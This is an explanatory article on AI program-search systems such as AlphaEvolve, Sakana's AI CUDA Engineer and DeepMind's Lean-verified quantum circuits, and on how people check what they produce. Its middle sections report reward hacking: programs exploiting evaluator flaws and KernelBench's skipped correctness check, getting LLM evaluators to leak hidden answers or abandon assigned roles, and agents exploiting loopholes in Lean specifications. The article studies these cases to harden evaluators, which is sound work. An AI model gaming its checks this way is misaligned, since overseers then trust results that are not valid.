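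Li traces the advance to one lemma. The tensor in Strassen's 1986 work contains pieces that seem as if they should combine into one large matrix multiplication, but they use their shared part in conflicting ways. The laser method avoids the conflict by giving up some of the structure. The new lemma shows that, with enough copies, the pieces can be combined with negligible overhead. Applying the lemma to Strassen's original tensor immediately lowers his bound from 2.479 to 2.322, well below anything decades of refinement had produced.

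On 24 November, OpenAI proved that no method can do better, so ω is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes the proof and its formal version in the proof checker Lean. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2.

These results don't make small methods such as Strassen's obsolete. OpenAI's October proof showed that fast methods exist but didn't construct one. *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) and *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (Pass, 2026) soon supplied explicit ones. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", because its hidden constants are so large that it would save work only on matrices far too big for any computer.

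### A 593rd sphere, and other records

Matrix multiplication was one part of AlphaEvolve's mathematical work. On the 50-odd other problems, it matched the best known result in about 75% of cases, according to Novikov and colleagues. Of the 13 improvements, Davis put seven in elementary geometry, five in analysis and one in combinatorics. Some of the published changes are:

| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve | Change |
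|---|---|---|---|
| Side of a hexagon that holds a given number of unit hexagons (smaller is better) | 4.000 | 3.942 | 1.5% |
| Sums and differences of finite sets (larger is better) | 1.1446 | 1.1584 | 1.2% |
| Total radius of circles packed in a square (larger is better) | 2.6340 | 2.6358 | 0.07% |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (smaller is better) | 0.380926 | 0.380924 | 0.0005% |

The percentages don't measure importance, because a tiny improvement can reveal a better kind of construction and a large one may only mean that few people had worked on the problem. Some of these records were also easy to beat once people had similar tools, as ShinkaEvolve's circle packing showed.

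The best-known result concerns the *kissing number*, the largest number of equal spheres that can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. It is 6 in two dimensions, as you can check with coins, and 12 in three, which wasn't proved until 1953. In 11 dimensions, the largest known arrangement had 592 spheres until AlphaEvolve found one with 593.

The arrangement is a list of 593 sphere centres. If the spheres have radius 1, each centre must be exactly 2 units from the central sphere's centre and at least 2 units from every other centre in the list. A computer can check all 175,528 pairs, so nobody disputes the result.

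Davis questioned how much mathematicians would learn from AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres in 11 dimensions. It has one more sphere than the previous record, which closes about 0.4% of the gap to the proven upper limit of 868. Mikhail Ganzhinov had obtained the earlier record of 592 from a study of highly symmetric arrangements, and the 11-dimensional case takes up one paragraph of his 26-page paper. Davis thought Ganzhinov's approach was more interesting and more likely to lead to other results.

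AlphaEvolve's list of coordinates explains little, but it proves something that the symmetric construction could not, which is that 592 isn't the maximum.

### Programs for one size and programs for every size

In November 2025, Bogdan Georgiev, Javier Gómez-Serrano, Terence Tao and Adam Zsolt Wagner published *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which covers 67 problems. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known results in most cases and improved on several. The paper also includes problems where AlphaEvolve set no record, which partly meets Davis's request for the cases that Google had left out.

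The four mathematicians used AlphaEvolve to search for single objects, such as the arrangement of 593 spheres, and to write programs that had to produce a good object of any size. The evaluator scored each of these programs on several sizes. In some cases, this led to a formula that holds for every size.

Mathematicians still have to prove such a formula, because it can pass many tests and be false. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every n from 0 to 39. An evaluator that tested only those 40 values would give it a perfect score, but for n = 40 the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

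### How much did the evolutionary search contribute?

A new result doesn't show that the method used to find it was necessary. Dupont and colleagues' figures help show how much AlphaEvolve contributed, because they separate its gain from that of the researchers' own redesign. Most papers instead compare the final result with the previous record, which somebody may have set years earlier with far less computing power.

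*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* directly compares two simple ways of using a language model with more sophisticated evolutionary systems on mathematical bounds, the design of AI agents and machine-learning competitions. The simple methods did as well or better in all three areas. Results on the mathematical problems depended most on how experts had set up the search and what knowledge they had put in the prompt.

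This and the finding that every part of AlphaEvolve helped can both be true, because Novikov and colleagues compared the full system only with reduced versions of itself. A system can depend on all its parts and still do no better than a simpler one that experts have set up well.

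## Can a program exploit its scoring function, and does reading the code reveal it?

*Scorer exploitation* happens when a candidate program earns a high score through a flaw in the evaluator without solving the intended problem. AI researchers usually call this reward hacking, and NIST, the US standards agency, uses that term for the same problem in training AI models. Anyone can check AlphaEvolve's arrangement of 593 spheres, because a short program can test every pair. Many other problems are harder to score, so the evaluator has to approximate, and a search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates will also keep those the approximation overrates.

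A program can exploit its scoring function without any intent to cheat, because a search for high scores also finds the evaluator's errors. Suppose an evaluator is right about 9,999 candidates in 10,000 and gives the other one an absurdly high score. Someone who picks a candidate at random will almost never see the error. A search that tries 100,000 candidates will find about ten of these errors, and one of them will get the top score. When AlphaEvolve evolves search programs, each program can try millions of objects, so even much rarer errors turn up. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) points out that an evaluator's approval is strong evidence only if the evaluator is reliable.

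### A route around a pond

Here is an invented example. The task is to find the shortest route from (−2, 0) to (2, 0) around a circular pond of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). The best route runs straight to the edge of the pond, follows the edge for a sixth of the way round, and then runs straight to the end. Its length is 2√3 + π/3, or about 4.5113. Each candidate program returns a list of stops, which this evaluator scores:

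```python
from math import dist, inf

def score(stops):                       # smaller is better
    route = [(-2, 0)] + stops + [(2, 0)]
    if any(x*x + y*y < 1 for x, y in route):
        return inf                      # a stop is in the water
    return sum(dist(p, q) for p, q in zip(route, route[1:]))
```

The evaluator tests the stops but not the lines between them. If a program returns an empty list, its path runs straight across the pond and scores 4. This flaw is easy to notice because 4 is the straight-line distance.

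A more careful programmer might also test a point every 0.1 units along each line. The empty list then fails, but a route that goes around the pond in 11 straight steps of about 0.095 units still passes. Each step cuts slightly across the water but is too short to contain a test point between its ends. The route scores 4.5109, which is 0.009% better than the true minimum. AlphaEvolve improved the record for Erdős's minimum overlap problem by less than 0.001%, so on an open problem an error of this size could be mistaken for a discovery. Reading the list of stops wouldn't help much, because a valid route would look almost the same, with its stops slightly further out.

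The programmer can fix this by calculating the point on each line closest to the centre and requiring it to be at least 1 unit away. No route can then score below the true minimum, apart from rounding errors. If the programmer allows for rounding by accepting 0.999999, the search will tend to find routes that use the whole allowance.

### Loose evaluators in AlphaEvolve's mathematical work

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* reports a "cheating phenomenon" in several AlphaEvolve experiments. The clearest case concerns graphs, which are sets of points with edges joining some pairs. The problem is to find the smallest possible share of triangles for any given share of edges. Mathematicians already knew the exact answer, so the experiment was a test of AlphaEvolve.

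AlphaEvolve had to supply 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges, joined neighbouring points with straight lines, and measured the area underneath. Smaller areas scored better, and AlphaEvolve soon produced one smaller than the proven minimum.

The straight lines were the mistake, because the true curve bulges above them between some of its points. A graph with half of all possible edges can have no triangles, while one with two thirds of them must have at least 22.2% of all possible triangles. At 58.3%, halfway between these, the straight line gives 11.1%, but the true minimum is 11.9%. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs so that the lines cut off as much of these bulges as possible.

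All 100 graphs were genuine, so nobody could have found the mistake by checking them one at a time. The mathematicians hadn't told AlphaEvolve what the mathematical problem was, so the language model could hardly have cheated on purpose. They noticed the mistake because they knew the right answer, but on an unsolved problem the same result would have looked like a new record.

The researchers fixed the evaluator with two proven facts. Removing edges never creates triangles, and the minimum share of triangles rises at most three times as fast as the share of edges. From each point, the new evaluator draws a horizontal line to the left and a line with a slope of 3 to the right. The true curve can't rise above any of these lines, so the area under the lowest of them is never smaller than the area under the curve. With only the two graphs in the example, the new evaluator would give a triangle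 share of 22.2% at the halfway point instead of 11.1%. AlphaEvolve could lower that figure only by supplying a real graph between those two. After the fix, its results converged to the correct curve.

The first problem the mathematicians tried had a similar flaw. The evaluator had to integrate a function numerically, estimating the area under it from a limited number of its values. AlphaEvolve always ended up with a highly irregular function that made the estimate badly wrong and earned an impossibly high score. The mathematicians say they would now allow only step functions with steps of a fixed width, which a computer can integrate exactly. They improved the records for several related problems using such functions. One of these functions has 50,000 steps and is too irregular to plot easily, so irregularity isn't a reliable sign of cheating.

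Some evaluators blocked loopholes in advance. One problem is to find how many infinitely long cylinders of equal radius can all touch one another. The distance between two nearly parallel lines is hard to calculate accurately, so the evaluator required every contact to fall inside a cube with sides of 100 units. Another problem is to find a polygon in which every corner has four other corners at the same distance from it. A program could bring the error close to zero by crowding corners together, so the evaluator divided the error by the square of the shortest side.

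In another case, the evaluator's tolerance appears in the output program. AlphaEvolve had to find how far a stack of n blocks can lean over the edge of a table, and the answer is half of 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n block lengths. Its program calculates this and then subtracts `2 * FLOAT_TOLERANCE`, because the evaluator rejects any stack within one tolerance of tipping over. The subtraction is harmless, since it makes the stack slightly more stable, but it shows how closely a program can fit its evaluator.

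An evaluator can also score accurately but test too narrow a range of cases. For a tiling problem from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaEvolve was prompted for a method that worked on a square grid of any size, but the evaluator scored only grids whose side length was a perfect square, such as 36. AlphaEvolve found the best tiling for all of those grids, but its results on other sizes were inconsistent. FunSearch's bin-packing rules had a similar weakness on unfamiliar items.

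Two experiments used cheap language models as part of the evaluator. In one, the evolved program had to identify a hidden function by questioning a model that had been given the function and told not to reveal it. The best programs got the model to reveal it anyway, so the mathematicians limited its answers to yes or no. The other experiment was a logic puzzle with a top prize of $110. AlphaEvolve found a perfect strategy within minutes, but it earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards misunderstood complicated questions. Later programs reached $110 with questions that made the models abandon their assigned roles. Anyone reading the output programs would have seen this immediately, because the questions were in plain English and AlphaEvolve had written comments in the code about the cheap model's weakness.

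A surprising score can also mean that people have misunderstood the problem. On one question about polynomials, AlphaEvolve couldn't rule out as many possibilities as the mathematicians expected. When they studied its polynomials, they found that they had overlooked a consequence of one of their conditions. Another mathematician later proved the corrected inequalities.

### Sakana AI's CUDA Engineer

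In February 2025, the start-up Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which uses language models and evolutionary search to write kernels for Nvidia's graphics processors. The company said the kernels could run 10 to 100 times as fast as plain PyTorch, a standard library for AI programs (*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, 2025).

Other programmers tested the published kernels and quickly found problems. One measured a threefold slowdown. Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model* reports that Lucas Beyer of OpenAI found a subtle error in the code and said that two benchmark runs with "wildly different results" should have made the team stop and think.

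Sakana admitted the mistake within the week. In a statement quoted in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, it thanked a user called @main_horse for testing the kernels. It said the system had found "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let some kernels avoid the correctness check, and had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, said it had made the evaluator more robust, and promised to revise its paper.

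The benchmark was KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each involve writing a faster replacement for some PyTorch code. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) points out that KernelBench ran the original code before the new kernel. A kernel could therefore reuse the original's answer, which takes almost no time, instead of calculating its own. Sakana's memory exploit may have worked this way. Someone reading the evaluator could have noticed the risk from the order of the two steps.

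*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* also describes a flaw that is easier to find in the kernel. A graphics processor runs many threads at once, and in this kernel one thread could read another's result before it was ready. KernelBench graded the kernel as correct. Such an error may affect the output only occasionally, so a program can pass its tests by luck, but a specialist can see that the code doesn't make the threads wait for one another.

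### Hardening the kernel tests

Sakana's researchers later measured how much such flaws can distort results (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*). A newer system averaged a speedup of 3.13 times on 200 KernelBench tasks, but only 1.49 times when they left out the tasks with known flaws. Some of the kernels had fake speedups of 50 to 120 times.

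A very small number of fake results can distort an average this much. If 98 kernels run 1.5 times as fast as the original and two appear to run 80 times as fast, the average speedup is 3.07. The median would still be 1.5, so reporting both would make the problem much easier to spot.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had already identified about 40 flawed tasks. In some, the output hardly changed from one test to the next. In others, the correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could exceed them. Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, kept only 111 of the 250 tasks, partly because some of the rest had original code so inefficient that it was too easy to beat.

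Wiedemann and colleagues also found KernelBench's tolerance too loose, because it accepted any output within 0.01 of the correct value. If the correct values are all around 0.005, a kernel that returns only zeros passes. They instead required a relative error below 1% for at least 99% of the values. Returning zero for 0.005 is a relative error of 100%, so that kernel now fails. But up to 1% of the values can still be completely wrong, so a kernel that always miscalculated the last row of a 200-row table could pass. As a second measure, they proposed comparing the overall direction of the two sets of outputs, treated as long vectors, but a small error in one row would barely change the direction.

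Lange and colleagues built a benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input sizes and measures its speed in more than one way. They also had language models review kernels before testing them. The models predicted compilation errors with 82% accuracy, memory errors with 80% and numerical errors with 73%, on sets of 30 kernels where guessing would score about 50%. These reviews kept some bad kernels from reaching the hardware tests, but they missed too many errors to replace those tests.

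### Where an auditor should look first

The table shows where a careful reader could have found each flaw.

| Flaw | In the output program? | In the evaluator? | In the score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines between graphs | No | Yes | Yes, better than a proven limit |
| Inaccurate integration | Probably not | Yes | Yes, impossibly high |
| Language models playing the guards | Yes, in plain English | Partly | No |
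| CUDA Engineer's skipped check | Probably | Yes | Yes, suspiciously fast |
| Tolerance too loose for small outputs | Sometimes | Yes | Not always |
| Threads that don't wait | Yes, for a specialist | Only as a missing test | No |

An auditor with limited time should usually read the evaluator first. People wrote it, so they can explain what each line is for, and the same evaluator scores every candidate in the search. It is also often shorter than the programs it scores. The block-stacking evaluator is about 30 lines, while some of the search programs AlphaEvolve produced for arranging points on a sphere were long and obscure.

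Mathematicians who use AlphaEvolve also spend much of their effort on the scoring function. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports that the most time-consuming part of the project was revising the setup, including the scoring, until it matched the mathematical goal. *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026) lists designing scores that "genuinely reflect the intended mathematics" as one of the mathematician's main jobs.

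Reading the evaluator isn't enough, though. Four mathematicians worked on the graph problem, and they only realised that the straight lines were wrong after they saw the score. Evaluators can also reject good programs. *EvilGenie* (2025) took 154 hard problems from a programming benchmark and found nine with faulty or overly narrow tests. A language model identified seven of these, and the researchers found the other two only when they read records of AI systems attempting the problems.

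An unexpected score is therefore a useful warning. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, Adams, Patankar and Martin describe a coding model whose score on one benchmark jumped by 20% over a weekend of training. Its scores on other benchmarks didn't jump, which made them suspicious. They found that the test environment contained the project's version history, which presumably included the solutions. But a small false gain, like the one in the pond example, would not stand out.

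### Exact arithmetic, held-out tests and independent checks

Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but can be slow. For one problem, AlphaEvolve's score depended on the last place where a function changed sign. Ordinary computer arithmetic can miss a very shallow dip below zero, so the mathematicians wrote a fast, approximate evaluator and a slower one that used exact fractions. A team can use the fast version during the search and the slow one at the end, but it may then find that the search spent all its time on invalid answers.

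Exact scoring can also narrow the problem. To count how often points lie on lines, the mathematicians allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. The evaluator could then test exactly whether each point was on a line, but the restriction excluded some arrangements of points and lines.

Another option is to calculate a figure that cannot overstate the result. For a three-dimensional version of the problem of moving a sofa round a corner, the mathematicians estimated the volume of AlphaEvolve's sofa at 1.84 but could guarantee only 1.81. The guaranteed figure was still higher than the estimate of 1.77 for the best earlier design.

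Held-out tests use inputs that the search has never seen. They help only if those inputs differ from the earlier ones in a relevant way. For example, new random numbers in a table of the same size won't reveal that a kernel works only for that size. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) argues that the kernel benchmarks were flawed because they didn't require tests on sizes the search hadn't used. When Lange and colleagues tried their kernels on new sizes, two simple kinds lost some of their speed, while a more complex one kept its advantage. If a team runs the search 50 times and picks the program with the best held-out score, the held-out tests have become part of the search and no longer provide an independent check. AlphaDev's hash function raised a similar worry about tuning code to a public test suite.

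Independent reviewers can catch mistakes that the original team missed. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) describes a review of Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels. For each of 59 problems, the reviewers read the code of the fastest kernel marked correct, without running it. If the kernel exploited the test or merely called PyTorch, they rejected it and moved on to the next fastest until one passed.

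Wiedemann and colleagues reran some of Sakana's kernels on a different graphics processor. On 20 tasks with a single operation, the average speedup was 1.01, compared with the 1.42 originally reported. On 20 tasks that combined several operations, it was 1.61, compared with 1.59. The different hardware may explain the lower figure for single operations, so the drop doesn't prove that those kernels exploited a flaw. The researchers couldn't repeat this test for most other systems because the developers had published average speedups but not the kernels.

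## What can proof establish that reading cannot?

Tests cover only the inputs somebody tries, and a careful reader can still miss a case. In *formal verification*, somebody writes a specification, and a person or an AI system then writes a proof that the program meets it on every allowed input. A checker such as Lean checks each step of the proof. Lean's *kernel*, the small program that finally accepts or rejects the proof, applies a fixed set of logical rules and rejects any proof with a wrong step, regardless of who wrote it or how long it is.

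A proof can cover infinitely many inputs with one general argument. Insertion sort, for example, sorts everything after the first item and then inserts the first item where it belongs. An empty list is already in order, and inserting an item in the right place keeps an ordered list in order. So the routine sorts lists of one item, and therefore lists of two, then three, and so on. Checking AlphaDev's kernels didn't require this kind of argument, because a few test orderings covered every list of a fixed length.

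### What a sorting specification must include

In Lean, a specification for a sorting function could be:

```lean
theorem sort_correct (l : List Int) :
    (sort l).Pairwise (· ≤ ·) ∧ (sort l).Perm l
```

The part before `∧` ("and") means that no item in the output is larger than a later one. The part after it means that the output is a rearrangement (permutation) of the input. If the author left out the second part, this program would pass:

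```lean
def sort (l : List Int) : List Int := []
```

If a sorting program only has to produce output that is in order, it can always return an empty list. Requiring the output to be as long as the input wouldn't help much, because a program could return a list of zeros. If every output item also had to appear in the input, a program could repeat the first item and turn 3, 1, 2 into 3, 3, 3. Requiring the output to contain each value exactly as often as the input does rules out all these programs. The main sorting test in LLVM's library didn't check this until the AlphaDev patch.

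The full specification still allows a program that tries every arrangement until it finds one in order. Twenty items have about 2.4 quintillion arrangements, so the program would be correct but too slow to use. The specification also doesn't cover memory use, or the copying of comparators that O'Dwyer worried about in AlphaDev's patch. If the items were employees sorted by salary, the specification would also need to state whether employees with the same salary must stay in their original order. An engineer can add a theorem for each of these requirements, but only after thinking of the requirement.

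Many specifications also need a precondition. A *Hoare triple* combines a precondition, a program and a postcondition, which must be true when the program ends. A triple can be proved by working backwards. If `a` must be at least 10 after the line `a = b + 3`, then `b` must be at least 7 before it. Working backwards through AlphaDev's shortcut gives exactly the precondition in the library's comment, that `y` is at most `z`. With the weaker specification, which checks only the order, the method would also allow the input 2, 2, 1, for which the shortcut loses an item.

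Proof can also settle whether an evolved construction works beyond the sizes the evaluator tested. In the finite field Kakeya problem, the aim is to find a small set of points that contains a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction. According to the mathematicians' account, quoted in the Lean community's chat archive, an AI agent called Deep Think then proved it correct and derived a formula for its size. Another AI tool, AlphaProof, translated the whole proof into Lean.

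### Quantum circuits that nobody can test

Google DeepMind used formal verification on a larger scale in November 2026. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams of Gemini 4 agents designed quantum circuits and proved them correct in Lean. A quantum circuit is a sequence of operations, called gates, on *qubits*, the quantum counterpart of bits. An ordinary computer generally needs about 2ⁿ numbers to describe the state of n qubits. The smallest of the three circuits for scientific problems has 333 qubits, so describing its state would take about 10¹⁰⁰ numbers. The circuits also need far more resources than the first error-corrected quantum computers will have, so nobody can test them by running them.

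For each task, the researchers wrote a Lean file in which the agents had to fill in a circuit, the number of extra qubits it needed as workspace, its cost, and proofs of its correctness and cost. The cost is the number of qubits multiplied by the number of *T gates*, which take especially many resources to run on error-corrected machines.

The agents could edit any file in their workspace, so they could have cheated. For example, an agent could redefine "ordered" to mean "true" and then prove that any list is ordered, without changing the theorem's wording. It could also add a false *axiom* (a statement Lean accepts without proof) and use it to prove anything. A separate verifier therefore checked each submission in a clean environment. It compared the theorems and all the definitions they depend on with the originals, and rejected any submission with gaps or extra axioms.

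Teams shared their verified circuits on a wiki and discussed unproved ideas in online conferences every four hours. Because the verifier had checked the circuits, one team could build on another's work without anyone reviewing the code. On the photochemistry task, the lead passed from one team to another eight times after the first team's initial run.

The table gives four of the five tasks.

| Task | What Lean checked | Earlier cost | New cost | Reduction |
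|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculate arcsin to 25 bits | Error at most 0.000000125 on all 16,777,217 inputs | Over 1.08 × 10⁸ | 3.70 × 10⁵ | Over 290 times |
| Fusion: simulate a fast particle moving through hydrogen | Error at most 0.01 for every physically allowed electron state | 5.42 × 10¹⁵ | 4.59 × 10¹⁴ | 11.8 times |
| Photochemistry: simulate a molecule's nuclei and electrons | Error at most 0.01 for every state | 4.98 × 10¹⁵ | 6.06 × 10¹⁴ | 8.22 times |
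| Drug metabolism: find the low energy levels of an enzyme | Root-mean-square error at most 0.001 energy units | 1.09 × 10¹² | 4.37 × 10¹¹ | 2.49 times |

The fifth task was to find marked items in a list using several simultaneous queries. The new circuits needed up to 2.57 times fewer rounds of queries than earlier methods. The specification counted only queries, not other operations. The proved figures apply only to sufficiently large lists.

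### A shortcut that relies on physics

Like AlphaDev's shortcut, the largest saving in the fusion circuit is correct only under a precondition. Here the precondition is the Pauli exclusion principle, a law of physics that allows at most two electrons on any point of the circuit's grid. For n electrons on a point, the circuit needs 1 − n, and it calculates cos(πn/2) instead.

| Electrons on the point | 1 − n | cos(πn/2) |
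|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | −2 | 0 |

The formulas disagree at three electrons, but three electrons can't share a point. The cosine also stays between −1 and 1, however many electrons the qubits could represent. This limit matters because the number of simulation steps depends on the largest interaction the circuit must allow for. With this shortcut and a related change to how it handles distant particles, the circuit needs 12.8 times fewer steps, although each step takes 1.42 times as many T gates.

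A reviewer who read only the cosine formula might reasonably call it a mistake. Part of the Lean proof shows that at most two electrons can occupy a point, so the reviewer doesn't have to take that on trust.

The photochemistry agents couldn't use this kind of shortcut because the researchers, to match earlier work, had required that circuit to be correct on every state, including physically impossible ones. Shirobokov and colleagues give this as an example of how a specification can limit what the agents find.

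### Which savings were proved and which were estimated

Lean checked the costs of the new circuits, but the researchers calculated the earlier costs from published papers. Every reduction in the table therefore comes from comparing a proved number with an estimate. The researchers often made the comparison more favorable to the earlier methods. For the enzyme task, they updated the earlier method with recent improvements, which roughly halved its published cost.

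The arcsin comparison is less demanding. The earlier method dates from 2018, and the researchers acknowledge that a newer circuit for square roots could reduce the resources it needs by up to a factor of three, which would shrink the new method's advantage from 290-fold to about 100-fold. However, the earlier method was less accurate than the new one, and the estimate left out some of its smaller parts.

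Most of the reduction in the arcsin circuit's cost also came before the agents used Lean. They started with a restricted set of gates that ordinary computers can simulate in seconds, and reduced the cost to 498,168, about 217 times lower than the earlier method's. With Lean they reached 415,200, still using circuits that they could have tested by simulation. Only the final 11% reduction, to 369,800, used gates that made simulation impractical. For the three scientific problems, the agents could not test a full circuit by simulation.

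Researchers do not routinely prove a program's resource use as well as its correctness. *Formally verified harness for Shor's order finding algorithm with $O(n^{2+\epsilon})$ gate cost* (2026) describes a verified circuit for the main part of Shor's method of factoring numbers. To estimate the resources the circuit needs, the researchers exported it from Lean to a separate tool called Qualtran. They write that "the formal verification ends where Qualtran begins." They compared the translated pieces with the expected results on small cases, but a translation error could still give a correct circuit the wrong resource estimate.

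A proof of the resources a quantum computation needs covers only what the specification includes. For the scientific problems, the specifications left out preparing the starting state. The specifications also did not cover error-correcting codes or the physical layout of the qubits, which affect how long a real machine would take.

The photochemistry circuit has not been fully written out. It needs more than 3.3 million rotations, and the Lean proof shows that suitable ones exist and puts an upper bound on the number of gates they take. Nobody has calculated these rotations, so an engineer with the right machine couldn't run the circuit today. The rotations are computable in principle, and the earlier method has the same gap.

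### What people still had to read

Google DeepMind released the Lean library, the specifications and the verified solutions, so anyone can rerun the proofs. Nobody outside Google can rerun the checks on AlphaEvolve's chip circuits. Shirobokov and colleagues argue that people need to review only the specification, including its physical model and its rules for counting cost, to trust that a solution is valid. Reviewing it still takes an expert, because the fusion specification describes 218 electrons in the notation of quantum mechanics.

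The enzyme task shows how a plausible specification can go wrong. The circuit outputs a number, which a formula with adjustable constants converts into an energy. If the specification had covered only the lowest energy, a circuit with no gates could have passed because one of the constants could have stored the answer. The researchers noticed this and required the same circuit and constants to work for every energy level in a range 100 times as wide as the permitted error, which no fixed answer can do.

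Agents exploited how a specification counted Toffoli gates, a common type of compound gate, without improving the circuit, so the researchers had to revise the specification. Lean can't catch this kind of exploitation, because the theorem is true but isn't the one the researchers wanted. The researchers don't report how many loopholes they found, so their work doesn't show how often specifications miss what people intended, but it does show that specialists can miss loopholes when writing specifications in their own field.

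A correct specification can also fail to answer the question that matters. Chemists want to know the order of several closely spaced states of the enzyme. Ordinary computers have already solved this task's simplified model, but the order remains unresolved because effects the model omits are larger than the gap between two of the states. The permitted error is also too large to separate them. The researchers kept the model because it is a standard benchmark, and they expect their improvements to carry over to larger models.

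They did read the solutions afterwards, to explain the efficiency gains and look for ideas. The agents' Lean files became so long that the wiki also accepted slightly more efficient versions if they were at least 20% shorter, mainly because the agents can process only a limited amount of text at once.

### A gadget for MAX-4-CUT

AlphaEvolve's work on complexity theory combined an exact computer check with an ordinary human proof. MAX-4-CUT is the problem of dividing the points of a network into four groups so that as many connections as possible run between different groups. Finding the best division is impractical for large networks, so researchers study how close to the best score a fast method can guarantee to get. Earlier work had shown that guaranteeing more than 98.83% of the best score is *NP-hard*, meaning no fast method can do it unless P = NP. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial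 Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2025) used AlphaEvolve to lower this limit to 98.7%.

Their proof uses a *gadget*, a small pattern that translates one piece of a problem known to be hard into the new problem. A standard example translates the condition "x₁ or x₂ or x₃ is true" into ten simpler conditions, with an extra variable z:

```
x1      x2      x3      z
not x1 or not x2      not x1 or not x3      not x2 or not x3
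x1 or not z           x2 or not z           x3 or not z
```

If at least one of the three x's is true, some choice of z satisfies seven of the ten conditions. If all three are false, no choice satisfies more than six. Replacing every piece of a large problem with this gadget therefore turns a difference in the original problem into a difference in the number of satisfiable conditions. There are only 16 combinations to check, but the conclusion holds for problems of every size. Nagda and colleagues call this step from a finite structure to a general theorem "lifting".

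Small errors in these conditions matter. Their paper prints the last three with "not x" instead of "x". This appears to be a misprint, because seven conditions could then be true when all the x's are false. The example only illustrates the method, so this doesn't affect their results.

AlphaEvolve's gadget for MAX-4-CUT has 19 points, and some pairs have as many as 1,429 parallel connections between them. Each point can go in any of four groups, which gives about 275 billion combinations. Checking them all for every candidate gadget would have made the search far too slow.

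So the researchers used AlphaEvolve to speed up the checker. AlphaEvolve started from a simple program that tried every combination, and searched for versions that could check larger gadgets in an average of one second. The best version for MAX-4-CUT used *branch and bound*, which builds a combination one choice at a time and abandons it as soon as no completion could beat the best score so far. For 19-point gadgets, it was 10,000 times as fast as the original method.

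A checker could be fast because it was wrong, so the researchers tested each version on made-up problems and had a separate language model judge whether the code was correct. Each safeguard alone let some incorrect checkers through, but people who inspected the code found that the two together were enough. The original program was too slow to solve the larger test problems, so the researchers used answers from earlier evolved checkers. A mistake in one of those checkers could have passed into later versions.

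The theorem doesn't depend on the fast checkers, because the researchers rechecked the final gadgets with a brute-force program that tried every combination. An error in a fast checker could have made the search miss a better gadget, but it doesn't affect whether the published gadgets are valid. The final check used separate code but came from the same team. The paper lists the gadgets' connections, so other people can repeat the check.

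Google's public account, *AI as a research partner* (Nagda, Thakurta and Raghavan, 2025), explains that the result depends on both the gadget and the argument that lifts it to a general theorem. People wrote that argument, and mathematicians have to check it in the usual way. The brute-force check establishes that the gadget works, but doesn't explain why two points should have 1,429 connections between them.

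AlphaEvolve also found a gadget for the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest tour through a set of places. The gadget has 12 points and 20 connections, and the checker had to test about 40 million constraints, which took about a second. The resulting theorem shows that guaranteeing a tour less than about 0.91% longer than the shortest one is NP-hard. The previous figure was 0.86%.

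For a third set of results, AlphaEvolve had to find networks with an unusually large group of points with no connections between them. Finding the largest such group is slow, so the search supplied a group along with each network, and the evaluator only checked it. This worked for networks of up to 163 points. But the conclusions about how hard these problems are also depend on an unproved conjecture, so checking the networks exactly doesn't make the conclusions certain.

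### Programs with no complete specification

The circuits and gadgets had to meet exact requirements, but many of the programs these systems produce only have to perform well. An engineer could prove that Google's scheduling rule returns a finite number whenever a job needs both processor time and memory. But a proof about the code alone cannot guarantee that the rule will save capacity, because the amount it recovers depends on future jobs.

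The same is true of FunSearch's bin-packing rules. It is easy to prove that c14 never overfills a bin, because the surrounding code passes it only bins with enough room. That proof also holds for the problems on which c14 used more than twice as many bins as the lower bound. A mathematician could instead assume a distribution of item sizes and try to prove how many bins c14 would use on average. A user would then have to check whether the real items follow that distribution.

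A proof of one limited property can still be useful. An engineer might try to prove that increasing a penalty in AlphaEvolve's compiler rule never makes the compiler inline more functions. The proof would fail because of the bug that lets the threshold wrap around. The engineer would find the bug without suspecting it beforehand, although somebody would still have to decide that the property was worth proving.

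## Does reviewing the program amount to oversight of the system that wrote it?

Reading, testing and proof all check one program at a time. The search system that wrote the program will go on to write others, and the language model inside it may be doing quite different work elsewhere. People can therefore review a program carefully and become confident in it without learning more about the system that wrote it. Some researchers think reviewing the program is enough, because only the program goes into use.

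### The case for checking only the output

Engineers at a data centre could ask a language model to choose a machine for every job. They would then depend on the model each time a job arrived, and an unusual job or an update to the model could make it behave in ways nobody had tested.

Engineers can evaluate Google's seven-line scheduling rule without knowing how Gemini came up with it or whether Gemini is trustworthy. The rule always returns the same number for the same inputs, and it can't open a file or send a message. Engineers can test it on old records, try it on a few machines, and put the old rule back if it does badly.

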